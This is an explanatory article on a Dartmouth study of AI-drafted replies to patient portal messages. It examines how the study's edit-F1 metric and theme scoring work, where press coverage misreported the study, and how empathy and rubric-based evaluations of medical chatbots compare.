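# The Dartmouth study of AI-drafted replies to patients: empathy, overdiagnosis and overtreatment

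## What the study asked and how it was done

In August 2026, NEPM's public radio report *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* summarized a study from Dartmouth College and Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire. In the study, large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, drafted replies to patients' messages. According to NEPM, the drafts showed empathy, but the models overdiagnosed and overtreated, tending to name a cause and propose a remedy where a clinician would first have asked a question.

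In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) set out mainly to estimate how much work a clinician would have to put into an AI draft before sending it. They also measured how often the drafts discussed diagnosis and treatment compared with clinicians' own replies. This is looser than the medical meaning of overdiagnosis, which is diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the patient, or of overtreatment, which is giving treatment whose expected benefit does not justify its harm or cost. The researchers did not test whether the drafts' diagnoses were correct or follow any patient's health.

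### Portal messages and the work they create

A patient portal is the secure website or app through which patients write to their clinic and read its replies. As with email, a patient can write at any hour, and someone at the clinic answers later. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 366 studies of portal messaging in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Portal messaging spread from about 2010, encouraged by a federal law on electronic health records, and is now the portal function patients use most. They write about prescription refills, appointments, test results and symptoms. COVID-19 brought a surge in messages, and the volume stayed high afterwards.

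A study published in *JAMA* in June 2026 measured the growth in patient messaging, using records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 47,000 clinics that use software from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. The average patient sent 0.99 messages a year in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%, according to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026). Office visits also rose, by 17%. NYU Langone Health, whose researchers led the study, reported 1.34 billion patient messages over the six years and concluded that messaging supplements clinic visits without replacing them. Messages from clinicians and their staff also increased, from 4.59 to 5.7 per patient per year, according to the trade site Healthcare Dive.

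Much of this work falls outside office hours, and most of it brings in no separate payment. Medicare has introduced billing codes for portal messages, but a message qualifies only if it involves medical decision-making and takes more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health and co-author of the study, told NEPM that he arrives at 7 a.m., sees about 15 patients, leaves at about 6 p.m. and then answers messages, sometimes until 9:30. There can be roughly 500 messages a week.

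That number is far above the national averages. A physician with 2,000 patients who each sent 2.5 messages a year would receive fewer than 100 a week, even if every message went to that physician. An earlier study of more than 280,000 outpatient physicians, described in the American Medical Association (AMA) article *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up*, found that primary care physicians received about 10 requests for medical advice a week at the end of 2019 and 16 in March 2020. Burdick's 500 may include other kinds of inbox traffic. Every source shows an increase, though, and the AMA's figures also show primary care physicians' after-hours time in the records system rising from 10.6 to 11.3 hours a week between 2019 and 2022.

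### How AI drafting works in a clinic

Epic announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023, and many health systems have since adopted the tool, as the American Society of Nephrology recounts in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. The software sends the patient's message to a language model, which drafts a reply that appears beside the message in the clinician's inbox. Staff at one New York health system could start from the draft, begin a blank reply or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, and nothing went to the patient until a person sent it.

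*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the research article behind that account, reports that 75 health professionals there used only 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Changing the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The system also drafted a reply to every incoming message, so clinicians had extra text to look through even for the 80% of messages that received no reply.

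Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in a national survey and estimated that 42% of US hospitals used AI to generate portal messages in 2025. Of those, 77% relied solely on the tool from their records vendor. Asser (2026), in *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems*, reported a smaller survey of 120 health systems, in which the share was 36% in 2026 after growing 80% in a year, which implies about 20% the year before.

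Use by individual physicians is lower. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of physicians said they used AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024. The hospital figure can be higher because a hospital counts as a user once it has the tool running, even if few of its doctors open the drafts.

Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. A minority took place in working clinics, mainly with Epic's inbox and OpenAI's GPT-4. Most used simulated messages or old ones with identifying details removed. The Dartmouth study is similar to this larger group, but it is much bigger than most of them, and its researchers trained some of their own models.

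### The authors and their questions

The paper has seven authors. Parker Seegmiller, the first author, is a doctoral candidate in the laboratory of Sarah Preum, an assistant professor of computer science at Dartmouth. Joseph Gatto, Ganza Belise Isingizwe and Rohan Ray also came from computer science. The two authors from medicine were Burdick, who sees patients and teaches at Dartmouth's medical school, and Sarah Greer, a former Dartmouth Health physician.

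Seegmiller and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on January 16, 2026. They presented it on July 7 in San Diego at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on language and computing, and it appeared in the proceedings. Dartmouth publicised it that month in *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. The trade publication Patient Care Online covered it on July 9 in *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), and the radio report followed on August 17.

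The authors asked three questions. What makes a good clinician reply to a patient's message? How can a computer estimate how much editing a draft would need, so that researchers can test thousands of drafts without paying clinicians to read them all? And how can developers adapt a language model to write drafts that need less editing?

Two worries motivated the study. If clinicians have to rewrite most of a draft, the tool takes up the time it was supposed to save. If they are busy, they may send patients a poor draft unedited. The paper calls the first problem unreliability and the second irresponsibility. Its experiments mainly address unreliability, because they compare texts and do not observe which drafts busy clinicians send unedited.

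A model receives a patient's message and a summary of the patient's chart, then drafts a reply. The researchers compare this draft with a reference reply, which a clinician wrote to the same message. A score called edit-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much of the two texts match. The "edits" are estimated from the difference between the two independently written replies, and no clinician in the study edited a draft.

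### The conversations

The study used about 610,000 portal messages sent between January 2020 and September 2024 in primary care at Dartmouth's rural hospital system. The researchers kept each message in which a patient started an exchange and a clinician replied. This left about 146,000 message-reply pairs from 10,105 patients aged 18 to 80, an average of about 14 pairs per patient. Women made up 64% of the patients. Older people sent a disproportionate share of the messages, with 65% coming from patients over 55, according to Dartmouth.

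Seegmiller and colleagues used about 144,000 of these pairs to train models and set aside the other 2,000 as a source of test cases. The split matters because a model can do well on a message from its training data simply by repeating the reply it learned.

Every case also included a summary of the patient's chart as it stood before the message. It listed the patient's age range and gender, current medical problems, up to ten recent encounters with their diagnoses, and outpatient medications. One published example describes a woman between 35 and 40 with an underactive thyroid and long-standing back pain, then lists her recent diagnoses and her medicines with their doses.

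This summary had no separate section for laboratory values or for the notes that doctors write after a visit. A clinician can open the full record, remember the patient or ask a colleague. The model had only the summary, so it lacked some of the information in real replies. The authors give this as one reason why the drafts matched poorly with the replies clinicians had actually sent.

### Eight themes in a reply

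The researchers developed eight categories, which they call themes, to compare replies by kind of content. The examples here follow those in the paper.

| Theme | Example of what a reply might do |
|---|---|
| Empathy | Praise a patient's progress in tapering off a medicine |
| Symptom questions | Ask whether the pain has been only in the lower back |
| Medication questions | Ask whether the patient has been taking an antibiotic regularly |
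| Medical assessment | Explain that iron levels look normal |
| Medical planning | Arrange a blood test |
| Logistics | State that the clinic can offer telehealth only within the state |
| Care coordination | Promise to get in touch when results arrive |
| Contingency planning | Tell the patient to call the triage line if dizziness occurs |

The team first held one-to-one interviews with two primary care physicians and nine primary care nurses, all of whom answered patients on the same portal. Some questions were general, such as what the clinician hoped to achieve in a reply. Others started from a sample message, and the interviewer might change a detail of the case and ask how the answer would change. The interviews produced a first list of what a good reply should include.

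Three authors, one of them a primary care physician, then took 25 real clinician replies and gave every sentence a narrow label, called a frame, such as "explanation of test result". They grouped related frames into themes. They did this in four rounds, each with a new batch, covering 100 messages in all. Two more primary care physicians helped settle the final list of eight themes and 67 frames.

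The researchers combined clinic replies with interviews because the replies show what clinicians do under pressure but may leave out things the same clinicians consider good practice, which interviews bring out. The result therefore partly describes portal replies and partly sets a standard for them.

The themes are broad, which limits what a count of them can show. Medical assessment includes reassurance about a normal test as well as a guess at a new disease, and medical planning includes blood tests as well as drugs. A draft counted under either theme does not necessarily contain a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation, let alone an unnecessary one.

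### Three sets of test messages

The researchers built three test sets, which differ in where the messages came from and in who answered them.

| Test set | Messages | Authors of the reference replies | How they wrote them | Average reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 300 real messages | 4 primary care nurses | For pay, with ample time, on a form listing the themes | 53 words |
| Synthetic | 100 semi-synthetic messages | 1 primary care physician; 2 nurses also answered 40 of the messages | For pay, on the same form | 70 words |
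| Real-time | 300 real messages | 196 clinicians | In the course of ordinary work, through the portal | 55 words |

For the ideal set, the researchers wanted replies free of the pressures of a normal day, so they asked the nurses what they would write with unlimited time. They paid the nurses $50 for every ten replies, which they expected to take an hour. The online form showed the message and the chart summary, followed by a separate text box for each theme. The box for contingency planning, for example, had a prompt to outline a backup plan if one applied.

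Such a form is bound to influence what people write. A clinician who sees an empty box labelled for empathy is more likely to add a kind word than one who sees a blank reply window. The nurses could leave boxes empty and often did, and their replies averaged 53 words, slightly fewer than the replies sent in real time. Still, the ideal and synthetic sets represent what clinicians write when reminded of the eight themes, and the researchers later used the same themes to score the drafts.

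The researchers created a synthetic set because real messages contain private health information and they could not publish them. They gave a language model a small number of de-identified real messages and had it write 100 new ones like them. Each new message came with a real chart summary, also de-identified. A primary care physician with more than 15 years of experience answered all 100. Two nurses, each with at least five years of experience, also answered 40 of them, so the researchers could see how much the three clinicians agreed.

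The real-time set is the closest to everyday practice but also the least tidy. Clinicians' replies vary greatly in length and often include stock paragraphs, such as instructions to call a COVID-19 hotline. Some replies depend on facts missing from the chart summary.

The replies also differ in content between sets. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 5% of their replies in the real-time set, 23% in the ideal set and 79% in the synthetic set. The study's findings about clinicians therefore depend heavily on which set is used.

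The comparison also depends on the clinicians' jobs. Nurses wrote all 300 replies in the ideal set, but Patient Care Online wrote of alignment with "physician response standards". This matters for a claim about overdiagnosis because registered nurses in the United States do not ordinarily make medical diagnoses or prescribe drugs. A nurse who asks three questions and books an appointment may be doing what the job requires, while a physician might have answered the same message with an opinion. The synthetic set is only a partial check because it had a single physician, and one doctor's habits are a narrow basis for a comparison with doctors in general.

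### Six models, three of them trained

Seegmiller and colleagues tested two groups of models. The local models were Llama3-8B, from Meta; Aloe-8B, a version of Llama adapted for healthcare; and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. With about eight billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training), each is small enough to run on a hospital's own equipment. The researchers kept all real patient data on a secure server and ran these models there.

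This arrangement is useful to hospitals because messages need not leave the building. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They rated the drafts of two hospital-managed systems above Epic's, though some of the clinical recommendations still caused concern.

The frontier models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and GPT-OSS from OpenAI. For these larger models, the researchers changed only the prompt (the written instructions that accompany each message), using two versions. The zero-shot prompt supplied the message and the chart summary with a one-line instruction to respond "as though you were their doctor". The thematic prompt also briefly described the eight themes and said that good replies are typically concise.

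The researchers also gave the local models both prompts, and adapted these models in three other ways. They put five similar past exchanges in the prompt as examples, trained the models on the 144,000 pairs of messages and replies, and trained them further with their own method, TADPOLE, which uses pairs of better and worse replies.

The one-line instruction told every model to write as the patient's doctor, but the standard of comparison for the ideal set was a nurse's reply. Some of the extra medical opinion in the drafts may have come from this instruction. The study was not designed to separate that effect from a general tendency of the models, which would have required a second run with an instruction to write as a nurse.

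Press accounts blurred most of these distinctions. The researchers trained only the three local models on patient data. They ran the frontier models only on the 100 semi-synthetic messages, because they would not send real patients' messages to outside companies' systems. NEPM reported instead that they had trained six models on more than 146,000 conversations and had run all six on real, anonymised messages. TADPOLE also involved only the local models, but Dartmouth's own article said the team applied it to "the six commercial LLMs", and Patient Care Online repeated the claim.

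Both Dartmouth and NEPM also named ChatGPT among the systems tested. The study actually used GPT-OSS, a separate OpenAI product. It is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The paper may have contributed to the mix-up, since it groups GPT-OSS with the "commercial" models and shortens its name to "GPT" in the results.

A more serious error concerns the setting. Dartmouth called the work a study of "an online patient portal that uses AI to draft responses" and gave an example in which "the portal's AI" answered a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea. The draft suggested that she change her diet while she adjusted to her acid reflux drug, and a physician "replaced" it with a question about pregnancy. This description could easily lead readers to picture a doctor catching a mistake in a live system. Patient Care Online went further and listed drafts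 "from the portal system" alongside those from the six models, as if the portal had a seventh model of its own.

Dartmouth Health did not permit the researchers to use their models on live messages, which the paper lists as a limitation, and no draft went to a patient. The replies in the real-time set date from 2024 or earlier, before the researchers generated drafts to compare with them. The researchers also did not have clinicians or patients review the drafts in depth. NEPM stated that some physicians did not want to use AI after the models' errors, but the paper's experiments could not have produced that finding.

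All six models date from 2024 or 2025. The scores reflect how those models wrote under those prompts, and a hospital that buys a drafting tool at the end of 2026 will probably get a newer model.

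## How the study counts the edits a draft would need

To calculate edit-F1, Seegmiller and colleagues assume that the reference reply is exactly what the clinician wants to send. The clinician would then have to add anything in the reference reply that the draft lacks, and delete anything in the draft that has no counterpart in the reference reply. They make this comparison twice, once for the content of the sentences and once for their themes.

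### Matches, additions and deletions

The content score takes five steps:

1. A program splits the reference reply into sentences.
2. For each of these sentences, a language model called the judge searches the draft for text with the same meaning.
3. If the judge finds such text, the program counts an expected match (EM). If not, it counts an expected addition (EA), because the clinician would have to write that sentence.
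4. The program removes all the matching text from the draft.
5. It splits what remains of the draft into sentences and counts each one as an expected deletion (ED).

The three counts give the scores:

- precision = EM / (EM + ED)
- recall = EM / (EM + EA)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the reference reply that the draft already covers. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. A very long draft may cover everything the clinician wanted to say and still get a low F1, because the clinician would have to delete most of it.

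As an example that is not from the paper, suppose a model writes a draft of 10 sentences and the clinician's own reply has 4. Two of the clinician's sentences each match one sentence in the draft. That makes 2 matches, 2 additions and 8 deletions. Precision is 2/10, or 0.20, recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and F1 is 0.29.

The count weights every sentence equally. A missing "thank you for writing" lowers the score as much as a missing instruction to stop taking a drug. Correcting one wrong dose in an otherwise good sentence would count as a deletion plus an addition, if the judge noticed the error.

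The published F1 averages differ slightly from what the formula gives when applied to the average precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the thematic prompt had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43, which give an F1 of 0.27, but the paper reports 0.26. Averaging the F1 scores of individual replies produces this kind of gap, which doesn't affect the findings.

### What the saving is measured against

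According to the paper, edit-F1 gives the expected reduction in a clinician's editing load if additions and deletions count equally. The best content score, 0.26, was therefore reported as a 26% reduction in edits. The baseline for that reduction is not stated, but it can be derived from the formulas.

In the invented example, the clinician can turn the draft into the desired reply with 8 deletions and 2 additions, or 10 edits. Deleting the whole draft and writing the reply from scratch would take 10 deletions and 4 additions, or 14 edits. Editing the draft saves 4 of those 14 edits, or 0.29, which is the same as F1. This is always true, because F1 also equals 2EM / (2EM + EA + ED). The bottom of this fraction is the number of edits needed to replace the whole draft, and the top is the number saved by keeping the matches.

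In the example, a clinician without an AI tool writes 4 sentences, while a colleague with the draft writes 2 and deletes 8. The draft saves writing 2 sentences but adds 8 deletions, so it reduces work only if deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one. Deleting is usually quick, but the clinician has to read a sentence before deciding to remove it, and edit-F1 doesn't count reading. A draft can therefore have a positive edit-F1 and still take more effort than writing the reply from scratch.

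Dartmouth reported that adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate can "reduce editing by 26%". The 0.26 behind that figure came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with the thematic prompt, which the researchers had not adapted to any individual physician. In the same article, Burdick guessed that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. If that means 30% of the draft's sentences, precision would have to exceed 0.70, and Gemini's was 0.20.

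### The model that finds the matches

Deciding whether two sentences match takes judgement, so the researchers labelled 500 examples by hand to train and test the judge. Each example paired a sentence from a clinician's reply in the synthetic set with a whole draft by Aloe-8B. Three of the researchers either copied out the matching part of the draft or wrote "NO MATCH". They accepted a match if the clinician would not have to rewrite the text to convey the same meaning, and they consulted two clinicians about doubtful cases.

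In one example, a clinician asked whether the patient had eaten anything out of the ordinary. The draft included a question about recent changes in diet or significant stress, and the authors accepted the match. In another, the clinician invited the patient to report any trouble getting a medication. The draft contained only a general invitation to share questions or concerns, which the authors considered too vague. Some decisions were generous. For example, the authors matched a sentence of thanks and sympathy with a draft sentence that contained only thanks.

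The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3-8B on 450 of the examples. On the other 50, it agreed with the human labels 96% of the time, compared with 17% before this training. It correctly identified every case with no match. Where a match existed, its answer overlapped with the labelled text in 92% of cases and reproduced it exactly in 84%.

The judge's 96% score looks better than it is because most of the test examples were non-matches. The paper's figures imply about 36 non-matches among the 50 examples, so a model that always answered "NO MATCH" would have scored 72%. Only about 14 examples tested whether the judge can find a match when there is one. Its errors on those were missed or incomplete matches, which would make edit-F1 slightly too low.

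All 50 test drafts also came from one model answering synthetic messages. The study then used the judge for other models' drafts and for real patients' messages, which may differ in style. Seegmiller and colleagues caution that anyone using their judge on other data would have to validate it again.

### Scoring by theme

Two replies may have the same purpose but share no content. If the clinician asks where the pain is and the draft asks how long it has lasted, the questions don't match under the content score. The theme score is more lenient and counts a match when the same theme appears in both texts. A second model, the theme classifier, labels each sentence in both texts with one of the eight themes or with "other". Both questions would be labeled as symptom questions, so they would match. A theme found only in the draft lowers precision, and a theme found only in the reference reply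 lowers recall.

To build the classifier, one author labelled 225 sentences in consultation with two clinicians. The researchers trained a Llama model on 175 of them and tested it on the other 50. It labelled 41 of the 50 correctly, for an F1 score of 0.82. By label, F1 was 1.00 for symptom questions and 0.94 for empathy, but only 0.71 for medical planning and 0.67 for medical assessment. There were nine labels, so each label's score is based on only about six test sentences on average.

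The claim of overdiagnosis and overtreatment depends on assessment and planning, two of the themes that the classifier identifies less well. The labelled sentences also all came from Aloe-8B's drafts, so the test does not show how accurately the classifier labels clinicians' sentences.

Errors of this kind can affect long drafts more than short replies, because the study counts a reply as containing a theme if at least one of its sentences gets that label. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier wrongly labels 5% of unrelated sentences as medical planning. A 4-sentence reply with no planning in it would then have a 19% chance of being counted as containing some, and a 15-sentence draft with none would have a 54% chance.

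A more basic weakness of theme scoring is that a model can score well on a theme by including it every time. If a share p of the reference replies contains a theme, a model that always includes it has a recall of 1, because it never misses the theme, and a precision of p, because it is right in that share of cases. Its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). If half of the clinicians' replies contain the theme, the model scores 0.67 even if it can't tell when the theme belongs.

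The table shows the results of this formula on the synthetic set. For comparison, it also shows the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the thematic prompt, which scored best overall, and how closely three clinicians' replies to 40 of the messages matched one another.

| Theme | Share of reference replies | Score for always including it | Gemini's score | Clinicians compared with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
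| Empathy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Symptom questions | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Medication questions | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Medical assessment | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Medical planning | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Logistics | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Care coordination | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Contingency planning | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

For medical assessment, all three frontier models scored 0.50 with both prompts, exactly what a model would get by offering an assessment every time. Gemini scored higher than the clinicians, who got 0.38, but this isn't evidence that it was better at identifying when an assessment was appropriate.

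The overall theme score has the same problem. A model that touched on all eight themes in every draft would score about 0.7 on the synthetic set, ahead of Gemini's 0.64. It would score only about 0.5 on the ideal set, where the nurses' replies contained fewer themes. The theme score is therefore more useful for finding themes that a model leaves out, such as Gemini's missing medication questions, than for showing that it includes a theme at the right moments.

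### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians do not score much better than 0.26 out of 1 when their replies are compared with one another. The researchers took the 40 synthetic messages that one physician and two nurses had all answered, and treated each person's reply as a draft for each of the other two, which gave six pairings and 240 comparisons. The average edit-F1 was 0.24 for content and 0.62 for themes.

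Two reasonable replies can differ a lot, as in one published example where a patient with seasonal allergies asks for an appointment or something stronger than over-the-counter medicine. One clinician expresses sympathy and asks which medicines the patient has tried and what has helped. Another asks six questions, tells the patient to call for an appointment, and adds that the triage nurses can help if the symptoms get worse. If the second reply were the draft for the first, only the question about which medicines have helped would plausibly match, giving 1 match, 1 addition and 7 deletions, and an F1 of 0.20.

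Comparing Gemini with the clinicians gives the scale a rough benchmark, since a draft that scores 0.25 is about as close to the reference reply as another professional's answer. But Gemini's 0.26 does not show that it predicts a clinician's reply better than a colleague would. Gemini's score covers all 100 synthetic messages and uses the physician's replies as the reference, while the clinicians' 0.24 covers 40 messages and includes nurses' replies as references. There were also only three clinicians, with different jobs, which is too few to show how much clinicians differ in general.

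Seegmiller and colleagues attribute the low agreement to individual judgement and preference, and conclude that developers should adapt models to each clinician. Some of the clinicians they spoke to said, for example, that contingency plans burden patients more than they help. Having clinicians answer the same message twice, some weeks apart, would show how much of the variation comes from stable preference and how much from chance.

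The three clinicians were almost unanimous on medical planning, that is, whether to propose tests or treatment in a first reply. All three left it out in 93% of the 40 cases. Their theme score for it is still only 0.07, which the paper cites as an example of how much individuals differ. But F1 doesn't count it as agreement when two replies both omit a theme, so the score can be close to zero even when people nearly always make the same choice. The clinicians agreed far less about medical assessment: all three included it in 3% of cases, all three left it out in 33%, and they split in the rest.

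### One reference reply or a list of criteria

The researchers deliberately used a single reference reply because they were measuring how much a particular clinician would change a draft, which is different from how good the draft is. A correct and helpful draft scores badly if the clinician preferred another approach, and a draft scores better if it repeats a mistake in the reference reply.

The method probably overstates how much clinicians would edit the drafts in practice. A clinician who starts from a draft may keep a useful sentence that they would not have thought of themselves, but edit-F1 counts it as a deletion. Comparing each draft with several clinicians' replies and taking the best match would reduce this problem, but would require paying more clinicians to write replies.

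Other researchers look for mistakes directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) criticises the field's reliance on "superficial metrics such as edit distances", which count changes in the text regardless of their clinical importance. The researchers made a detailed list of error types and had a language model check drafts for them. It found 0.69 errors per draft overall, but only 0.27 in the drafts that clinicians had chosen to use. Edit-F1 is less superficial than a count of changed words because the judge compares meanings, but it still gives the deletion of a dangerous sentence the same weight as the deletion of an unnecessary one.

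The most common alternative is a rubric, a list of things a reply should or should not do. The best-known example in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed with 262 physicians. A language model checks each reply against the criteria for that conversation. A reply might gain 10 points for asking about fever, gain 5 for offering an appointment, and lose 10 for recommending an antibiotic without an examination. A reply that did all three would earn 5 of the 15 available points.

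Rubrics allow for different good answers and let researchers score doctors and models on the same scale. With edit-F1, the reference reply is the standard, so its author gets a perfect score by definition. In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for 5,620 real online consultations in China. They used the doctor's original reply only to help draft the criteria, which physicians then revised, and did not show it to the grading model. On a sample of 200 cases, replies that doctors had sent in routine practice scored 50 out of 100, about the same as the best model's 51. Doctors with ample time and reference materials scored 60.

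OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' own questions to a chatbot, gave the opposite result. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access, while ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The format may have counted against the physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that when models beat doctors on the original HealthBench in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that doctors do not usually write chat-style answers.

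A longer reply has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, but edit-F1 penalises every sentence the clinician did not write. A thorough draft of 15 sentences could therefore score well on a rubric and badly in the Dartmouth study. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses that test, notes that length can influence automated grading.

Rubrics can also miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took models' answers to questions from three medical tests and planted one error in each answer, such as a wrong dose or an unsupported extra diagnosis. They scored both versions with the same rubric, and the most common result was a tie. They then calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The figure was 0.599 for HealthBench, which has 11 criteria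 per question, and close to 0.5 for HealthBench Professional, which has about 2. The people who write a rubric cannot list every wrong statement a model might add. Edit-F1 would count an added diagnosis as a deletion, but it would count a harmless addition the same way.

Doctors also disagree when they grade with rubrics. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a given criterion. Physicians grading the same reply on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and 82% was specific to the case. This result is reason for caution about the Dartmouth team's proposal to adapt models to individual clinicians, although grading a reply is a different task from writing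 one. If clinicians' choices in writing also vary mainly from case to case, a model that has learned one clinician's habits may still predict that clinician's next reply poorly.

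## Whether AI drafts are more empathetic

According to NEPM, the study found that AI messages can be more compassionate and empathetic than doctors' messages. Sarah Preum, whose laboratory ran the study, called empathy a "low hanging fruit" for language models. But Seegmiller and colleagues measured empathy only by counting the replies that contained at least one empathetic sentence. They did not measure how empathetic each reply was, and no patient rated the drafts.

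### Counting empathetic sentences

The AI drafts were slightly more likely than clinicians' replies to include an empathetic sentence. Local models with the zero-shot prompt included one in 94% of their drafts, averaged over the three test sets, compared with 85% of clinicians' replies. In the real-time set, clinicians included one in 81% of their replies.

The study's category for empathy is broad. The nurses and physician filled in a form that gave four examples of empathy: acknowledging the patient's problem, encouraging the patient's efforts, asking for patience and thanking the patient. A draft that thanks the patient for writing but ignores their worry counts the same as one that responds to the worry.

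Preum told NEPM that doctors are often pressed for time and may focus on solving the problem. Dartmouth also compared the models with "physicians crunched for time". The test sets give little support to this explanation. The nurses who wrote the ideal set had ample time and a text box labelled for empathy, but only 76% of their replies contained any, compared with 81% in the real-time set. The physician who wrote the synthetic set's reference replies used the same form and included empathy in 99% of them. Because different people answered different messages, the figures cannot isolate the effect of time, but personal habit could explain them at least as well as haste.

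Besides reporting how often the models include empathy, the paper concludes that they generate "quality" empathetic content. Its main evidence is a theme score of 0.99 on the synthetic set, which a model can get by including empathy in every reply. The best local models' scores on the other sets are also about what that approach would get. They scored 0.87 on the ideal set, where always including empathy would score 0.86, and 0.89 on the real-time set, where it would score 0.90.

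The models did much less well on the content score, which is more demanding. Only about 30% of the clinicians' empathetic sentences had a match in the draft, but clinicians matched each other at the same rate. A clinician who cares about the exact wording would therefore usually have to change the draft's empathetic sentences.

Training on real replies made the models' drafts more uniform. If the real-time set is typical, about four in five of those replies contained empathy, but 97% of the models' drafts did after this training, and 99% did after TADPOLE. The models learned to include empathy but not when clinicians leave it out. Putting five past exchanges in the prompt lowered the share of drafts with empathy to 77%, below the clinicians' share.

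### When people judge the replies

Other researchers have asked people to rate empathy directly. In the best-known study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022. Three health professionals from a team of five compared each pair of answers without knowing who had written which. The evaluators gave the chatbot an average of 3.65 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians 2.15. They rated 45% of the chatbot's answers and 5% of the physicians' as empathetic or very empathetic, and preferred the chatbot's answer in 79% of 585 evaluations.

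The physicians in that study were volunteers answering strangers on a public forum, which poorly represents a clinic where doctor and patient know each other. The raters' initials match those of five of the paper's authors, so the raters presumably knew what the study was testing. They could often have guessed which answer came from the chatbot, since its answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52.

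In 2024, researchers at NYU Langone Health ran a similar test with messages from a patient portal. Sixteen primary care physicians rated replies by a language model and by health professionals, and gave the model's replies higher marks for communication style and empathy. The model's replies were also longer, more complex and harder to read, and contained more subjective and positive language. A patient portal is closer to the Dartmouth setting than a Reddit forum is, but the raters were again clinicians.

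Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed both of these studies and 13 others. AI replies received significantly higher empathy ratings in 13 of the 15. The two exceptions both concerned dermatology. Thirteen studies had usable data, and in these the AI replies scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine. Fourteen of the 15 used improvised measures of empathy, often a single question.

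A newer review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reached a similar result. Its pooled difference across 10 studies was 1.02 standard deviations, according to a commentary by Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026), *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* The two reviews overlap, so they are only partly independent.

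Patients and clinicians sometimes judged the same replies differently, but neither group was consistently more favourable to AI. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed a study of replies to questions about lupus. Rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's Chinese-language replies as significantly more empathetic than those written by other rheumatologists, while patients saw no significant difference. For the English replies, patients favoured ChatGPT by 1.32 points out of 10, while rheumatologists saw no significant difference. In one of the dermatology studies, physicians rated the human replies as more empathetic, and lay raters tended to agree.

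The "patients" in these studies were usually people with the relevant condition who read replies to somebody else's question. Mishuris and colleagues object that these readers rated a written answer outside any continuing relationship. They argue that empathy in a clinic also depends on timing and on how the clinician responds as the patient reveals more.

The largest test with lay readers reused the Reddit material. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, recruited 1,454 US adults through two crowdsourcing websites. Each read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5. Readers again found the chatbot more empathetic, by 0.65 points in one analysis and about 1 point in another. The lead was 1.5 points among the health professionals in the original study.

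Ruben and colleagues used 65 of the original 195 exchanges, after excluding those in which the reply asked for more information. They excluded only 12 for this reason, but clinicians often wrote such replies in the Dartmouth study's synthetic set. The result therefore cannot show whether patients would find a warm answer more empathetic than a good question.

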